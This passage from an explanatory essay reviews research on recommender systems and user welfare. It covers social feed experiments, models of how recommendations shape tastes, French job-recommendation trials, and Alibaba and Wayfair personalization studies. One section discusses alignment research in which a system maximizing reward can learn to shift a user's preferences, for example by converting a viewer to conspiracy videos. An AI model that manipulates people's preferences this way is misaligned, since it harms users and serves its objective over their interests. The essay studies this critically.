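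This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. And if years of algorithmic ranking steadily added activists to people's lists, long-term users of the algorithmic feed should follow many more activists than long-term users of the chronological feed. But 12.5% of the participants who used the algorithmic feed before and during the study followed an activist, compared with 12.0% of those who used the chronological feed throughout.

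Those two groups had chosen their feeds before the study, so the asymmetry may have another cause. People who seek out a chronological feed may react more strongly to the algorithm than people who accept the default. The asymmetry is also less certain than it looks in the table. On the Trump question, for instance, the margins of error are wide enough that the two true effects could be equal and opposite. The asymmetry is clearer for policy priorities.

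In an earlier experiment, during the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Gauthier and colleagues point out that this experiment only switched an algorithm off, and that switching off X's algorithm had no measurable effect either. The Meta result therefore doesn't rule out that the algorithms had already influenced people, but it isn't evidence that they had. X's feed may also differ from Meta's in what it promotes.

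An algorithm that keeps learning can also complicate attempts to change behavior. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found that a short-video platform's reminders to go to sleep increased late-night use. They criticize the usual evaluations of such interventions for ignoring that the recommender learns from how people respond.

### Accurate predictions and bored listeners

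No experiment on a feed has lasted long enough to observe how tastes change over years, but the economist Samsun Knight has modeled what could happen. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight assumes that people need to hear an unfamiliar style several times before they enjoy it, and that they tire of it if they hear it too often. If so, engagement with a song reflects both how good it is and how often the listener has heard that kind of music.

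In an invented example, a listener gets 8 units of enjoyment from a favorite song when it is fresh, but 4 when an app plays it every day. A song in a new style gives 2 units at first and 9 after ten plays. The app tries the new song twice, records a 2 each time and goes back to the favorite, for which it correctly predicts 4 each day. If the app had played the new song ten times and then alternated the two, the listener could have had 8 units one day and 9 the next, provided a day's rest kept both songs fresh.

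In Knight's model, a platform can make this mistake in two ways. It may treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality and overlook the effect of its past recommendations. Its predictions become accurate because it keeps recreating the conditions in which they hold, which Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium. Or it may understand how familiarity works but judge results over weeks, even though tastes take years to develop. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a further pattern called "straddling", in which the platform plays a good item until people are sick of it and a poor one just often enough to confirm that it is poor. The platform never finds out that people would enjoy the good item again after a rest.

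Some prediction error can therefore increase listeners' total enjoyment over time, because mistaken recommendations give them a break from their favorites and expose them to unfamiliar music. Too many mistakes reduce their enjoyment, because the platform loses useful information. A company could get the same benefit on purpose by giving new styles a longer trial.

Knight checked these results with 1,000 simulated trials, which test the model's logic but not its assumptions about people. As the main historical example, Knight thinks an engagement-driven algorithm might have buried hip-hop in the late 1970s. But human gatekeepers rejected hip-hop too, and radio stations avoided it for years. It survived because people could hear it elsewhere, such as at block parties, so the danger depends on how much of people's listening a single curator controls.

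*Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) reports that, in tests, a new Spotify system meant to broaden people's podcast listening raised discovery of new shows by up to 14.3% and listening outside their habits by up to 5.4%. The tests did not measure whether listeners tire of familiar material more slowly, as Knight's model predicts.

### Experience that teaches people nothing

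Knight's listeners acquire new tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) instead models people whose tastes never change but who have to discover them. If a platform never shows someone a kind of film, they can't learn from experience that they like it. In the model, they may fail to learn this even when they see that kind of film all the time.

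A film combines several features, and the viewer experiences only the total. Let $\beta$ be the list of what each feature is really worth to the viewer, $\hat\beta$ the viewer's current estimates, and $x$ the amount of each feature in a film. Apart from luck, the viewer's surprise on watching it is

$$x \cdot (\beta - \hat\beta).$$

Suppose a viewer thinks that science fiction and a certain comedian are each worth 4 to them, when the true values are 6 and 2. If the platform recommends science fiction films starring the comedian, the viewer expects 8 and gets 8, so they go on overrating the comedian and underrating science fiction. A science fiction film without the comedian would correct the mistake, because it would be worth 6 instead of the expected 4.

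A provider that knows a viewer's errors could choose such combinations deliberately. Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider that doesn't know the errors can also slow learning, by recommending combinations that resemble what the person has consumed most. Recommending popular items together has the same effect. Breaking up familiar combinations speeds learning, and people learn the most when they are offered features one at a time.

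The model generously assumes that people remember everything they have consumed and weigh it as a statistician would. It also suits films better than playlists, because a listener hears each song separately and can tell which ones they enjoyed.

### Which preferences should count

If a system changes what people want, someone has to decide whether to judge it by the old preferences or the new ones. Micah Carroll, who co-wrote the Twitter audit, and his colleagues study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). They model a person whose preferences change over time and a system whose actions affect how they change. A reward function is a formula that scores outcomes, in this case by the person's preferences.

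An invented example shows why the choice matters. A viewer gets 8 units of enjoyment a day from local history videos and 1 from conspiracy videos. After ten days of watching only conspiracy videos, they get 10 units a day from those and would get only 3 from history. The table adds up the viewer's enjoyment over 100 days of each feed.

| Preferences used to judge | History feed | Conspiracy feed |
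|---|---|---|
| The viewer's original ones | 800 | 100 |
| Those the viewer holds on each day | 800 | 910 |
| Those of the converted viewer | 300 | 1,000 |

A system that maximized the middle row would convert the viewer, because ninety better days outweigh ten bad ones. This happens even though the row seems the most neutral, since it always uses the viewer's current preferences. Carroll and colleagues show that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward this kind of influence without anyone intending it. Planning over a shorter period reduces the incentive, because the system no longer counts the later gains. In the example, a system that looked only a day ahead would keep recommending history. But in Knight's model, planning over a short period also keeps people from acquiring tastes they would be glad to have.

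Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define a system's goal when users' preferences change. They find that each either permits influence people may not want or is so cautious that it rules out beneficial change. For example, judging by the original preferences protects the viewer from the conspiracy videos but would also have kept disco fans away from hip-hop.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that companies use past data to predict how a new recommender would change its users before they release it. They could then penalize changes that depart too far from "safe" ones, such as those that would happen without the system's interference. This worked in simulations, but on a real platform it would be hard to tell how people would have changed without the recommender. Even X's chronological feed,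 the obvious comparison, contains accounts that people found through the algorithm. Changes that happen without a recommender are also not always good for people.

It would help to know whether a person's tastes have changed or the person has only learned something. The science fiction fan had the same tastes all along, so their later judgment deserves more weight because it is better informed. The hip-hop listener disliked the music at first, so their tastes changed. A platform's logs would show low engagement followed by high engagement in both cases. Asking people whether they are glad of the change would not be enough either, because the viewer who now loves conspiracy videos would also say yes.

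## Job recommendations in the French public employment service

Behavior can be a poor guide to what people want even when they choose carefully and their tastes stay the same. Applying for a job, for example, takes effort, so people are less likely to do it on impulse than to click on a video. But an application shows only that the job seemed worth trying for, which depends on the applicant's chance of getting it as well as on how much they want it.

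Researchers in the Vadore project, a collaboration between the French research centers CREST and LISN and the public employment service, France Travail, estimated how much job seekers lose when recommendations ignore this difference. They modeled job search, showed almost 50,000 job seekers recommendations from competing algorithms, and calculated how far each algorithm fell short of the best ranking possible under their model. The study defines welfare as the job seeker's expected gain from a recommendation, which excludes any effect on employers.

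### What a vacancy is worth before anyone applies

In the model, each vacancy has a utility $U$, which covers pay, commute and whatever else the job seeker cares about, and a probability $p$ that they get the job if they apply. An application costs $k$ in time and effort, and a rejection costs a further $R$. Let $v$ be the value of staying unemployed and continuing to search, with everything on the same scale. Applying is worthwhile if $U$ exceeds

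$$U^* = v - R + \frac{k+R}{p}.$$

Suppose $v$ is 10 and the two costs are 0.1 each. If a person has a 0.4 chance of getting a job, the job is worth applying for when its utility is above 10.4. If the chance is only 0.1, the utility has to be above 11.9, because the person can expect many failed applications for every success.

The surplus, $\Delta = U - U^*$, is the margin by which a job clears this threshold. No platform knows exactly how attractive a job will seem, because someone who reads the advertisement notices things the data leave out. The model adds a random amount $\varepsilon$ for these, and the job seeker applies if $\Delta + \varepsilon$ is positive. If $\varepsilon$ follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on $\sigma$, the value of showing someone the vacancy is

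$$p\,\sigma \log\left(1+e^{\Delta/\sigma}\right).$$

The expression after $p$ is the average margin over the threshold, counted as zero when the person does not apply. They apply with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$, which depends on the surplus but not separately on $p$.

A job with a utility of 11.9 and a hiring chance of 0.1 is exactly at the threshold above, as is a job with a utility of 10.4 and a hiring chance of 0.4. Both have a surplus of zero, so with $\sigma = 1$ the job seeker has a 50% chance of applying to each. But the first is worth 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, and the second is worth 0.4 × log 2, or about 0.28. If either job turns out on reading to be 1 unit better than the data suggested, applying gains the job seeker an average of 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

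A ranking by predicted applications treats these two jobs as equal, and it can also put the wrong job first. If the long shot had a surplus of 1 and the likelier job a surplus of −0.5, the job seeker would apply to them with probabilities of 73% and 38%, but the likelier job would still be worth more (0.19 against 0.13). The inversion problem arises here without any temptation or regret. The job seeker is right to apply in each case, and the platform's error is treating a yes-or-no decision as a measure of value.

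Ranking vacancies by predicted hires, the chance that someone both applies and gets the job, comes closer but still undervalues jobs people would love. A vacancy with a surplus of 3 and a hiring chance of 0.1 has a 9.5% chance of ending in a hire, while one with a surplus of 0 and a hiring chance of 0.2 has a 10% chance. The second therefore ranks higher, even though it is worth 0.14 and the first is worth 0.30. This error nearly disappears when people apply to very few of the vacancies they see, which matters in the French data.

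### Jobs people ask for and jobs they can get

France Travail's own software compares vacancies with the search criteria and profile that people give when they register. The Vadore team built an approximation of it, in which occupation and skills each get about a third of the weight, commuting distance a tenth and pay about 7%. They also trained a machine-learning system, Vadore.0, on past hires, so it ranks vacancies mainly by the person's chance of being hired.

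The two systems rarely rank vacancies the same way. For job seekers in transport and logistics, the vacancy that best matched their criteria typically came 3,093rd out of 18,873 in the ranking by hiring chances. In *Designing labor market recommender systems*, Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues (2021) calculated that the median job seeker would need 12 applications to have an even chance of getting a job if they followed the hiring predictions, and 54 if they followed the criteria. The jobs that were easier to get often did not meet people's requirements on pay or type of contract. Women, experienced workers and people who could not travel far stood to give up the most.

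### Two experiments by email

In March 2022 the team invited 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 of them opened a list of ten vacancies. The team randomly chose which of five algorithms produced each person's list. One algorithm ranked vacancies by search criteria, one was Vadore.0, and three combined the two. For example, a combined algorithm could take the half of a shortlist with the best hiring chances and sort it by search criteria.

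People clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies in the criteria ranking. The half-and-half mixture raised the rate by 0.64 percentage points, and Vadore.0 raised it by 0.46. Applications rose by about 0.07 points with each, which could be due to chance. The team took the results as evidence that both kinds of information matter, but the mixture's lead over Vadore.0 was too small to establish that mixing helps.

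The second experiment, in June 2023, gave clearer results. The team invited 150,000 job seekers from the same region, and 30,973 took part. This time the algorithms included Application, which predicted what people would apply for, and Vadore.2, which predicted hires using search criteria and predicted applications as inputs. Another algorithm mixed Vadore.2 with the criteria ranking. XGBoost predicted hires with a different machine-learning technique, to check whether the technique mattered. The table shows each algorithm's lead over the criteria ranking.

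| Algorithm | Rating out of 10 | Clicks (percentage points) | Applications (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vadore.0 | +0.30 | +0.75 | +0.09 |
| XGBoost | +0.40 | +1.00 | +0.22 |
| Vadore.2 mixed with criteria | +0.58 | +1.14 | +0.22 |
| Vadore.2 | +0.64 | +1.17 | +0.29 |
| Application | +0.80 | +1.28 | +0.38 |

All of these leads are statistically significant except Vadore.0's in applications. People applied to about 0.3% of the vacancies in the criteria ranking, so Vadore.2 and Application roughly doubled the rate. Because Application predicts applications, it would be expected to lead on that measure. But participants also gave its vacancies the highest ratings, and those ratings don't depend on the economic model.

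The criteria ranking came last on every measure in both experiments, which is a problem for proposals to fix recommender systems by asking people what they want. Participants gave it an average of 4.9 out of 10 in the second experiment. The weights, which the employment service chose, may partly explain the result. The service gave commuting distance a third as much weight as occupation, but when the team estimated weights from applications in transport and logistics, the two counted about equally. The criteria may also have been out of date, because people state them at registration and those invited to the first experiment had been unemployed for an average of 15 months.

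Part of Vadore.2 and Application's lead over Vadore.0 may also come from better software rather than a better choice of what to predict. Vadore.2 re-ranks the 1,000 best vacancies from Vadore.0 with a more powerful model, and Application has a similar second stage (Bied, 2025, *Designing Job Recommendation Algorithms for Job Seekers*). The registry entry dates from September 2025, two years after data collection ended, so it can't show that the team chose its outcome measures in advance.

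### Scoring the algorithms

The model assumes that people consider both the job and their chances of getting it. To test this, the team used the experiments' random assignment of algorithms, which meant that similar people saw vacancies with different hiring chances and different matches to their criteria. Both affected applications, so job seekers apparently have some idea of which jobs they can get. The team estimates that raising the predicted hiring chance from 2% to 6% had about the same effect as improving the match with someone's criteria by 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

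To score the algorithms, the team didn't need to observe utility directly. If $a$ is the probability that someone applies, the value formula with $\sigma = 1$ becomes

$$-p\log(1-a),$$

so predictions of applications and of hires are enough. The team first estimated $p$ from the vacancies people had applied to, using the scores that the different algorithms gave them. They estimated $a$ from all the recommended vacancies in the same way, and combined the two into a value for each vacancy. Finally, they applied the formula to every vacancy available at the time and picked the ten best for each person, which gave them an estimated optimum. They fitted the estimates on one half of the participants and evaluated the algorithms on the other, repeating this with 500 random splits.

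| Algorithm | Chance of applying | Chance of a hire after applying | Value as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search criteria | 0.25% | 0.43% | 24% |
| XGBoost | 0.49% | 1.14% | 61% |
| Vadore.0 | 0.44% | 1.38% | 63% |
| Vadore.2 mixed with criteria | 0.55% | 1.54% | 73% |
| Application | 0.68% | 1.36% | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | 0.60% | 1.87% | 91% |
| Estimated optimum | 0.66% | 1.94% | 100% |

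Ranking jobs by predicted applications lost about 17% of the value that recommendations could have given job seekers, compared with 76% for ranking by their search criteria. Vadore.2 recovered nearly half of that 17% loss. The application-based algorithm also did better than the two algorithms that predicted only hires. One likely reason is that people avoid hopeless applications, so data on where they apply also contains some information about where they could be hired. The jobs it recommended offered about three times the chance of being hired as those ranked by search criteria, although it wasn't trained to predict hiring.

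The inversion problem therefore occurred in this setting but was small, and the researchers warn against generalizing. They call rankings by applications "theoretically fragile" because a system that persuaded people to apply much more often could widen the gap between applications and value. In the worked example, where people apply half the time, the ranking failed badly.

Any single recommendation matters very little. If the estimated rates held for ten recommendations a week over 50 weeks, the optimum would produce 6.7 hires per 100 job seekers, Application 5.5 and the criteria ranking 1.6. Differences of that size would matter a good deal in a region with several hundred thousand job seekers, provided the rates held at that scale.

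### A welfare estimate with few hires behind it

Because people applied to under 1% of recommended vacancies, each algorithm's average value differs from its average predicted chance of a hire by less than 1%. The welfare comparison is therefore mostly a comparison of expected hires, with each hire valued about equally. The values are similar because the assumed shape of $\varepsilon$ implies that people who apply to a rarely chosen vacancy gain about the same on average, whatever the job. Nobody measured how much better off participants were in the jobs they took. The index is also not in euros, unlike estimates of consumer surplus from retail.

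The experiments produced very few hires. The first produced three, and the rates reported for the second imply about 32 among nearly 310,000 recommendations, so each half of the second sample contained only around 16 hires from which to learn what predicts success. Vadore.2 appeared in four of the second experiment's fifteen groups but produced only about four of the 32 hires, while the model would have predicted about ten. Its hiring rate was no higher than that of the criteria ranking. The shortfall may be bad luck, but the case for Vadore.2 as the best algorithm depends on the model, not on the hires it produced.

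The optimum used to evaluate these algorithms is also calculated partly from their own scores. Vadore.2's score was the only one that clearly predicted success after applying, and Application's was the strongest predictor of applying. Because the optimum relies largely on those two scores, it will tend to favor the algorithms that produced them. With better information about what people value, researchers might find that all of these rankings fall further short of the best possible ranking than the current optimum implies.

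The model also assumes that job seekers judge their chances correctly. If an applicant for the earlier long shot, with a hiring chance of 0.1, believes the chance is 0.4, they will apply to a job with a utility of 11 because it exceeds their perceived threshold of 10.4. The true threshold is 11.9, so each such application lowers their expected utility by 0.09. The platform would still record the application as evidence of a positive surplus. This worry has some basis in how people search, and *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), a randomized experiment with French job seekers, analyzes optimists and pessimists separately.

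Every participant received recommendations, so the experiments can rank the algorithms but can't establish whether any of them gets people into work faster than no recommendations would. The invitation was a single email, and only about a fifth of those who were sent it took part. They may have been unusually open to suggestions.

### When everyone gets the same advice

The model scores each recommendation as if nobody else received it. Suppose ten people share the same best vacancy, and each would have a 0.4 chance of getting it if they applied alone. Adding up their chances gives four expected hires, but there is only one job. If the service instead sent each person to a different vacancy where their chance was 0.2, it could expect two hires, even though each recommendation would score lower.

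In tests on past data, Alfonso Naya and colleagues found that their hiring-prediction algorithm concentrated people on the same vacancies and performed substantially worse once they allowed for competition. They reduced the problem with optimal transport, a mathematical method that matches two groups to get the best total result. It spreads job seekers evenly across vacancies, so some people see a job that is slightly worse for them but has fewer competitors.

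Field experiments differ on how serious the crowding is. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) tested suggested occupations and vacancy information with about 92,000 unemployed people in Denmark. In regions where fewer than half of job seekers received advice, it raised recipients' earnings and working hours by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. Where more than three-quarters received it, recipients did no better than people without it. Applications data suggested crowding, since people with similar profiles had received similar advice and were competing for the same kinds of work.

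*How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) found hardly any crowding in Sweden. The system it studied learned only from clicks, which are a weaker sign of welfare than applications because clicking takes almost no effort and doesn't commit the user to anything. The system still raised employment by about 0.7% within six months. The two results may be compatible, because the Swedish system recommended particular vacancies instead of whole occupations and changed people's overall search much less, raising total clicks by only 0.4%.

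The Swedish results also show that counting applications can exaggerate a benefit. Recommending a vacancy raised applications to it by 9%, which would have increased the chance of working there by 3.1% if the extra applications had been as successful as the others. The actual increase was about 2%, mostly because the extra applications went to jobs that were harder to get. Competition among recipients explained very little of the difference.

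Well-targeted job recommendations may have only a small effect on employment if few people follow them. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment, involving about 800,000 people, that directed French job seekers toward firms likely to hire. Applications to the recommended firms were 2.7 times as effective as applications to an average firm, but the rate at which people found short-term jobs rose by only 1%.

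The Vadore team designed a larger trial to measure both employment and crowding. According to its registration, *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France* (Nathan, 2025), the trial divides the region into 3,060 small labor markets. Vadore sends weekly recommendations to 25% of job seekers in some markets and 90% in others. In a third set, 25% of job seekers get recommendations from France Travail's existing system, and a fourth set gets neither. If crowding is serious, people who get Vadore's recommendations should do worse in the 90% markets than in the 25% ones. The registration lists no results, but it includes a plan to ask people who find work how satisfied they are with the job. Their answers could show whether hires that the welfare index counts as nearly equal are equally good for the people hired.

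## Online shops with and without personal data

The French job seekers all received recommendations that drew on information about them, so the experiments couldn't show what happens without it. On an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, the Chinese shopping company Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose products for some visitors to its home page. Sales from the home page to those visitors collapsed, which is some of the strongest evidence that software can infer from people's past behavior what they are looking for.

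### A home page for the average customer

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) studied 555,800 Alibaba customers. For a random half, the recommendation algorithm worked as usual, using data on their demographics and their past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the other half, it had data only on products and sellers, so it recommended whatever was popular at the time.

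Customers clicked on 4.5% of recommended products when the recommendations used personal data and 1.1% when they didn't. Without personal data, customers looked at a third fewer products on the home page and spent 81% less on products they found there. Sun's business school, CKGSB (2024), reports that the number of different products on display fell from 4 million to about 280,000. In the group without personal data, 1,000 products received almost 90% of the views.

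Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their home-page sales, and leading sellers lost 79%. An article by USC Marshall (2023), Sun's previous business school, reports that large merchants were not significantly affected, which is hard to reconcile with the 79% loss. The article also reports that browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people from smaller cities and towns.

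Alibaba's customers can also find products through the search bar. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, used the same experiment to see whether people did this instead. Customers without personalized recommendations bought 6.4% more through search, which made up for 52.8% of the lost home-page sales. These figures imply that search normally brought in nearly seven times as much as the home page, so sales through the two together fell by only about 5%. That is still a large effect for one change to one page, but it reflects how much customers' shopping changed far better than the 81% figure does.

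The home page had probably predicted some of the purchases that moved to search, but not caused them. Suppose 10% of customers buy coffee if it is listed first and 9% if it is second, while 5% buy a teapot if it is first and 1% if it is second. A ranking by predicted purchases puts the coffee first and sells 11 items per 100 customers. Putting the teapot first would sell 14, because most coffee buyers would still buy it in second place. PPC Land, a trade publication that distinguishes between predicting and causing a purchase, reported in 2026 that Alibaba had tested a new ranking model against a formula based on predicted clicks, purchases and spending. The new model raised sales by 0.36% over 41 days.

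Customers' searches give some idea of whether they already wanted the products. In categories such as clothing, where the home page without personal data showed 90% fewer products, customers searched for 9% more. They also used longer, more specific queries when products matching their past interests disappeared. This suggests that the personalized home page had been showing them things they already wanted.

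But customers saw four times as many groceries and furniture items, which have broad appeal, and searched for 20% more of them. The extra exposure may have reminded people that they needed garbage bags, or it may have made them want cushions they hadn't wanted before. Yuan and colleagues call this "demand formation", and sales figures alone can't show whether customers were usefully reminded or tempted.

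### Putting a price on a better ranking

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, estimated how much shoppers gained from personalization at a large online retailer. The retailer had randomly given some customers personalized rankings and others the same list of bestsellers. Personalization made people search and buy more. The researchers then fitted a model of how people search and used it to calculate consumer surplus.

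Models of this kind estimate tastes from purchases and the effort of searching from when people stop looking. Suppose shoppers are equally likely to buy a blue chair at $120 and an otherwise identical gray one at $100. The model then estimates that blue is worth an extra $20 to them. If they stop opening product pages once they expect another page to improve their choice by less than $2, the model values the effort of opening a page at $2. Now suppose a bestseller list would lead a shopper to the gray chair after eight pages, while a personalized list leads them to a blue one at the same price after three. The shopper gains $20 from the better chair and $10 from opening five fewer pages. The random assignment of rankings helps separate shoppers' tastes from their habit of clicking on whatever is near the top.

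Donnelly and colleagues also inferred the retailer's goals from its rankings. The retailer gave some weight to profit, which could have led shoppers toward products that suited them less, but personalized rankings still increased consumer surplus substantially. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) note in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that these gains were uneven across shoppers.

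In *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, Korganbekova and Zuber (2024) simulated what would happen if Wayfair, an American furniture retailer, could remember only the last seven days of each shopper's browsing, roughly the limit that Apple's Safari browser can impose. (Zuber works for Wayfair.) The ranking software's accuracy fell by nearly half, and estimated consumer welfare fell from $25 to $18. The results suggest that shoppers who cared most about price and those who found searching most burdensome would lose the most, because they would leave sooner or settle for something they liked less.

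Retailers may keep most of the gain from recommendations. *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) reports a field experiment in which recommendations created a surplus equal to 3.8% of sales. Two-thirds went to the retailer as extra revenue and one-third to consumers through lower prices. The retailer's share is probably overstated, since goods cost money to supply, but the consumers' share leaves out any benefit from a better match. For every recommended page people viewed, they viewed 0.63 fewer category pages and 0.14 fewer search pages. Wan, Kumar and Li (2023) point out in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* that recommendations can help by making a website easier to navigate, which doesn't require predicting anyone's taste very well.

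All these estimates largely take purchases at face value. The Alibaba researchers measured sales without trying to value them, while Donnelly and colleagues valued them using revealed preference. If the shopper picks the blue chair because it looks good in photos but dislikes it at home, the model still records a gain of $20.

Experiments that compare shoppers on the same website also miss any effect on prices. Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, used Expedia data on hotel searches to study a trade-off between better matches and price competition. If a website shows a hotel mainly to travelers who favor that kind of hotel, the hotel has less reason to undercut its rivals. Everyone may then pay more, even if nobody pays a personalized price. Both groups in an experiment would usually face the same higher price, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the increase.

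### Returns and repeat purchases at Wayfair

Customers' behavior after a purchase is a better test of whether they wanted the product. The Alibaba experiment lasted only seven hours, but Korganbekova and Zuber had data from a Wayfair experiment that ran from January 2020 to December 2021 and included 9 million people. One group saw rankings based on their own browsing, so someone who had clicked on blue dining chairs would see more blue chairs near the top on their next visit. The other group always saw bestsellers.

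Personalization had a much smaller effect at Wayfair than at Alibaba. Among 635,267 people shopping for dining chairs at Wayfair, personalization raised revenue by 2.1% and the number of purchases by 2.4%, and it didn't measurably change clicks. These shoppers had already told the website that they wanted dining chairs, whereas Alibaba's home page without personal data used no information about what each shopper wanted. Wayfair's two groups also saw the same products on their first visit, before the software had any browsing history to use.

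There was little sign that Wayfair was steering people toward products with high margins. Buyers in the personalized group chose items that were 0.5% more expensive, but the company's profit from them was not significantly higher.

The personalized group was also more likely to buy from the same category again. The difference was negligible a week after the first purchase, but from 30 to 500 days after it, the odds of another purchase were 2.2–3.9% higher. Some of these estimates are only borderline significant. Korganbekova and Zuber take this as a sign of satisfaction, since people often buy one or two chairs to try before buying the rest of the set. But the rankings stayed personalized after the first purchase, so returning customers saw a more relevant list, which could have led them to buy more even if the first chair disappointed them. Switching a random half of the buyers to bestseller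 rankings after their first purchase would help separate the two explanations.

Personalization seems to have hardly changed the overall rate of returns, which was about 6%. According to the paper's summary, people in the personalized group were 10% less likely to return a product, but this applies only to those who bought something the software had selected for them. Others in the group, who bought products from the rest of the list, returned them as often as people who saw bestsellers. Judging from the reported standard errors, purchases of selected products were only about 4% of the group's total.

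The comparison behind the 10% isn't random either. The software selects products that resemble what a shopper has already looked at, and people who buy such products may have had a clearer idea of what they wanted. A fairer comparison would use people in the bestseller group who bought products that the software would have selected for them. Even then, returns would miss customers who regretted a purchase but found it too much trouble to send back.

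The experiment suggests that personalization saved people some effort. The personalized group was slightly less likely to use filters and took 3.6% fewer days to buy, although the second result is borderline. Saving effort is a benefit even if not every purchase was a good one. But the amount people search doesn't always show whether personalization helped them. Donnelly and colleagues found that personalization made people search more, perhaps because they saw more products worth looking at.

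### Majority and minority tastes

At both companies, personalization helped sellers of less popular products. Wayfair's smaller sellers earned 20% more revenue with personalized rankings than with bestseller rankings. In the simulation with only seven days of browsing history, their revenue fell by 8.6%, because the software relies more on popularity when it has less data about shoppers.

*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models how this can happen even if an algorithm is designed only to give people what they like. Suppose 80 of 100 shoppers prefer modern chairs and 20 prefer antique ones. The algorithm uses these proportions and a noisy measurement of each shopper's taste to recommend the style that the shopper is more likely to prefer.

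If the readings are right 70% of the time for both groups, the algorithm labels 14 of the 20 antique lovers "antique", but also 24 of the 80 modern lovers, so most people with that label prefer modern chairs. Following the labels would please 70 people, while showing everyone modern chairs pleases 80, so the algorithm does best by ignoring the labels. All 20 antique lovers then get the wrong chair, even though the readings were as accurate for them as for the modern lovers.

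The result can reverse if the algorithm measures the minority more accurately. Suppose it always recognizes antique lovers but mistakes 20% of modern lovers for them. The "antique" label then covers all 20 antique lovers and 16 modern lovers. Since most people with this label prefer antique chairs, the algorithm shows antique chairs to all 36. Antique chairs are overrepresented, and some of the majority get the wrong recommendation.

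| Accuracy of the readings | Shoppers shown antique chairs | Antique lovers shown the right style | Modern lovers shown the right style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect for both groups | 20 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% for both | 26 of 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 70% for both | 0 of 100 | 0% | 100% |
| 100% for antique lovers, 80% for modern lovers | 36 of 100 | 100% | 80% |

Haupt proves that the share of people shown a minority's products can never be more than twice the minority's share of the population, so at most 40 of the 100 people here would see antique chairs. The algorithm recommends the chairs only to people who are at least 50% likely to want them, so antique lovers must make up at least half of those who see them.

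Haupt also states a theorem that equal noise can never give minority products more than the minority's own share. The second row of the table is a counterexample. With readings that are 90% accurate for both groups, the algorithm correctly labels 18 of the 20 antique lovers and mislabels 8 of the 80 modern lovers, so 26 people see antique chairs. The total exceeds 20 because there are more modern lovers to mislabel.

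The claim is more reasonable when readings fall on a continuous scale with bell-shaped errors, as in Haupt's main example. Suppose antique lovers have an average reading of 0 and modern lovers an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The algorithm shows antique chairs to about 16 of 100 people, and it gets the style right for 62% of antique lovers and 95% of modern lovers. If the standard deviation rises to 1, only about 6 people see antique chairs. So equal noise can still push recommendations toward the majority, depending on how much noise there is and what form it takes.

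Haupt does not measure these errors on a real platform, and it isn't obvious which group's tastes a shop would predict more accurately. Someone who looks only at antique chairs may be easy to identify, while a person with ordinary tastes might click on one out of curiosity or while shopping for a present. But a shop has fewer similar customers to learn from when someone's taste is unusual.

Alibaba's home page without personal data resembles the extreme case in which the readings of users' preferences contain no information and everyone gets the majority's choice. Even if personalized rankings do better than a list of bestsellers, they may still underrepresent unusual tastes. To find out, researchers would have to compare the rankings with what shoppers would choose if they knew about every product.

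A recommender can also misjudge what people like because it rarely shows them the products or videos that would reveal it. The sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues (2026) is an example from a short-video platform rather than a shop. The platform temporarily gave reminders featuring celebrities a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. Once the reminders had provided the missing data on those users' tastes, it began recommending more such videos.

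Retailers could use similar trials to discover tastes their software has missed, for example by occasionally showing antique chairs to people it has labeled "modern". They would still need to check whether people were happy with the result. For example, some of the late-night viewers who watched more celebrity videos when the platform offered them might have preferred to sleep.

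## Platforms that know more than their customers

Wayfair predicted its shoppers' tastes fairly well and seems to have made little extra profit on each sale. But a platform also decides which products to show and sometimes what to charge, so it can use accurate predictions to benefit itself as well as its customers.

### Products that look better than they are

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers a customer one product at a time. Each product is either good or bad, and the customer can find out which only by using it. Bad products, and only bad products, eventually produce "bad news", an event that proves they are bad. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something such as attractive packaging or a delayed cost hides the bad news for a while.

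The customer starts with an estimate of how likely the product is to be good and raises it as time passes without bad news, but cautiously, because they know that gloss exists. The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and charges exactly what the product seems worth to the customer at that moment, so the price rises with the customer's confidence.

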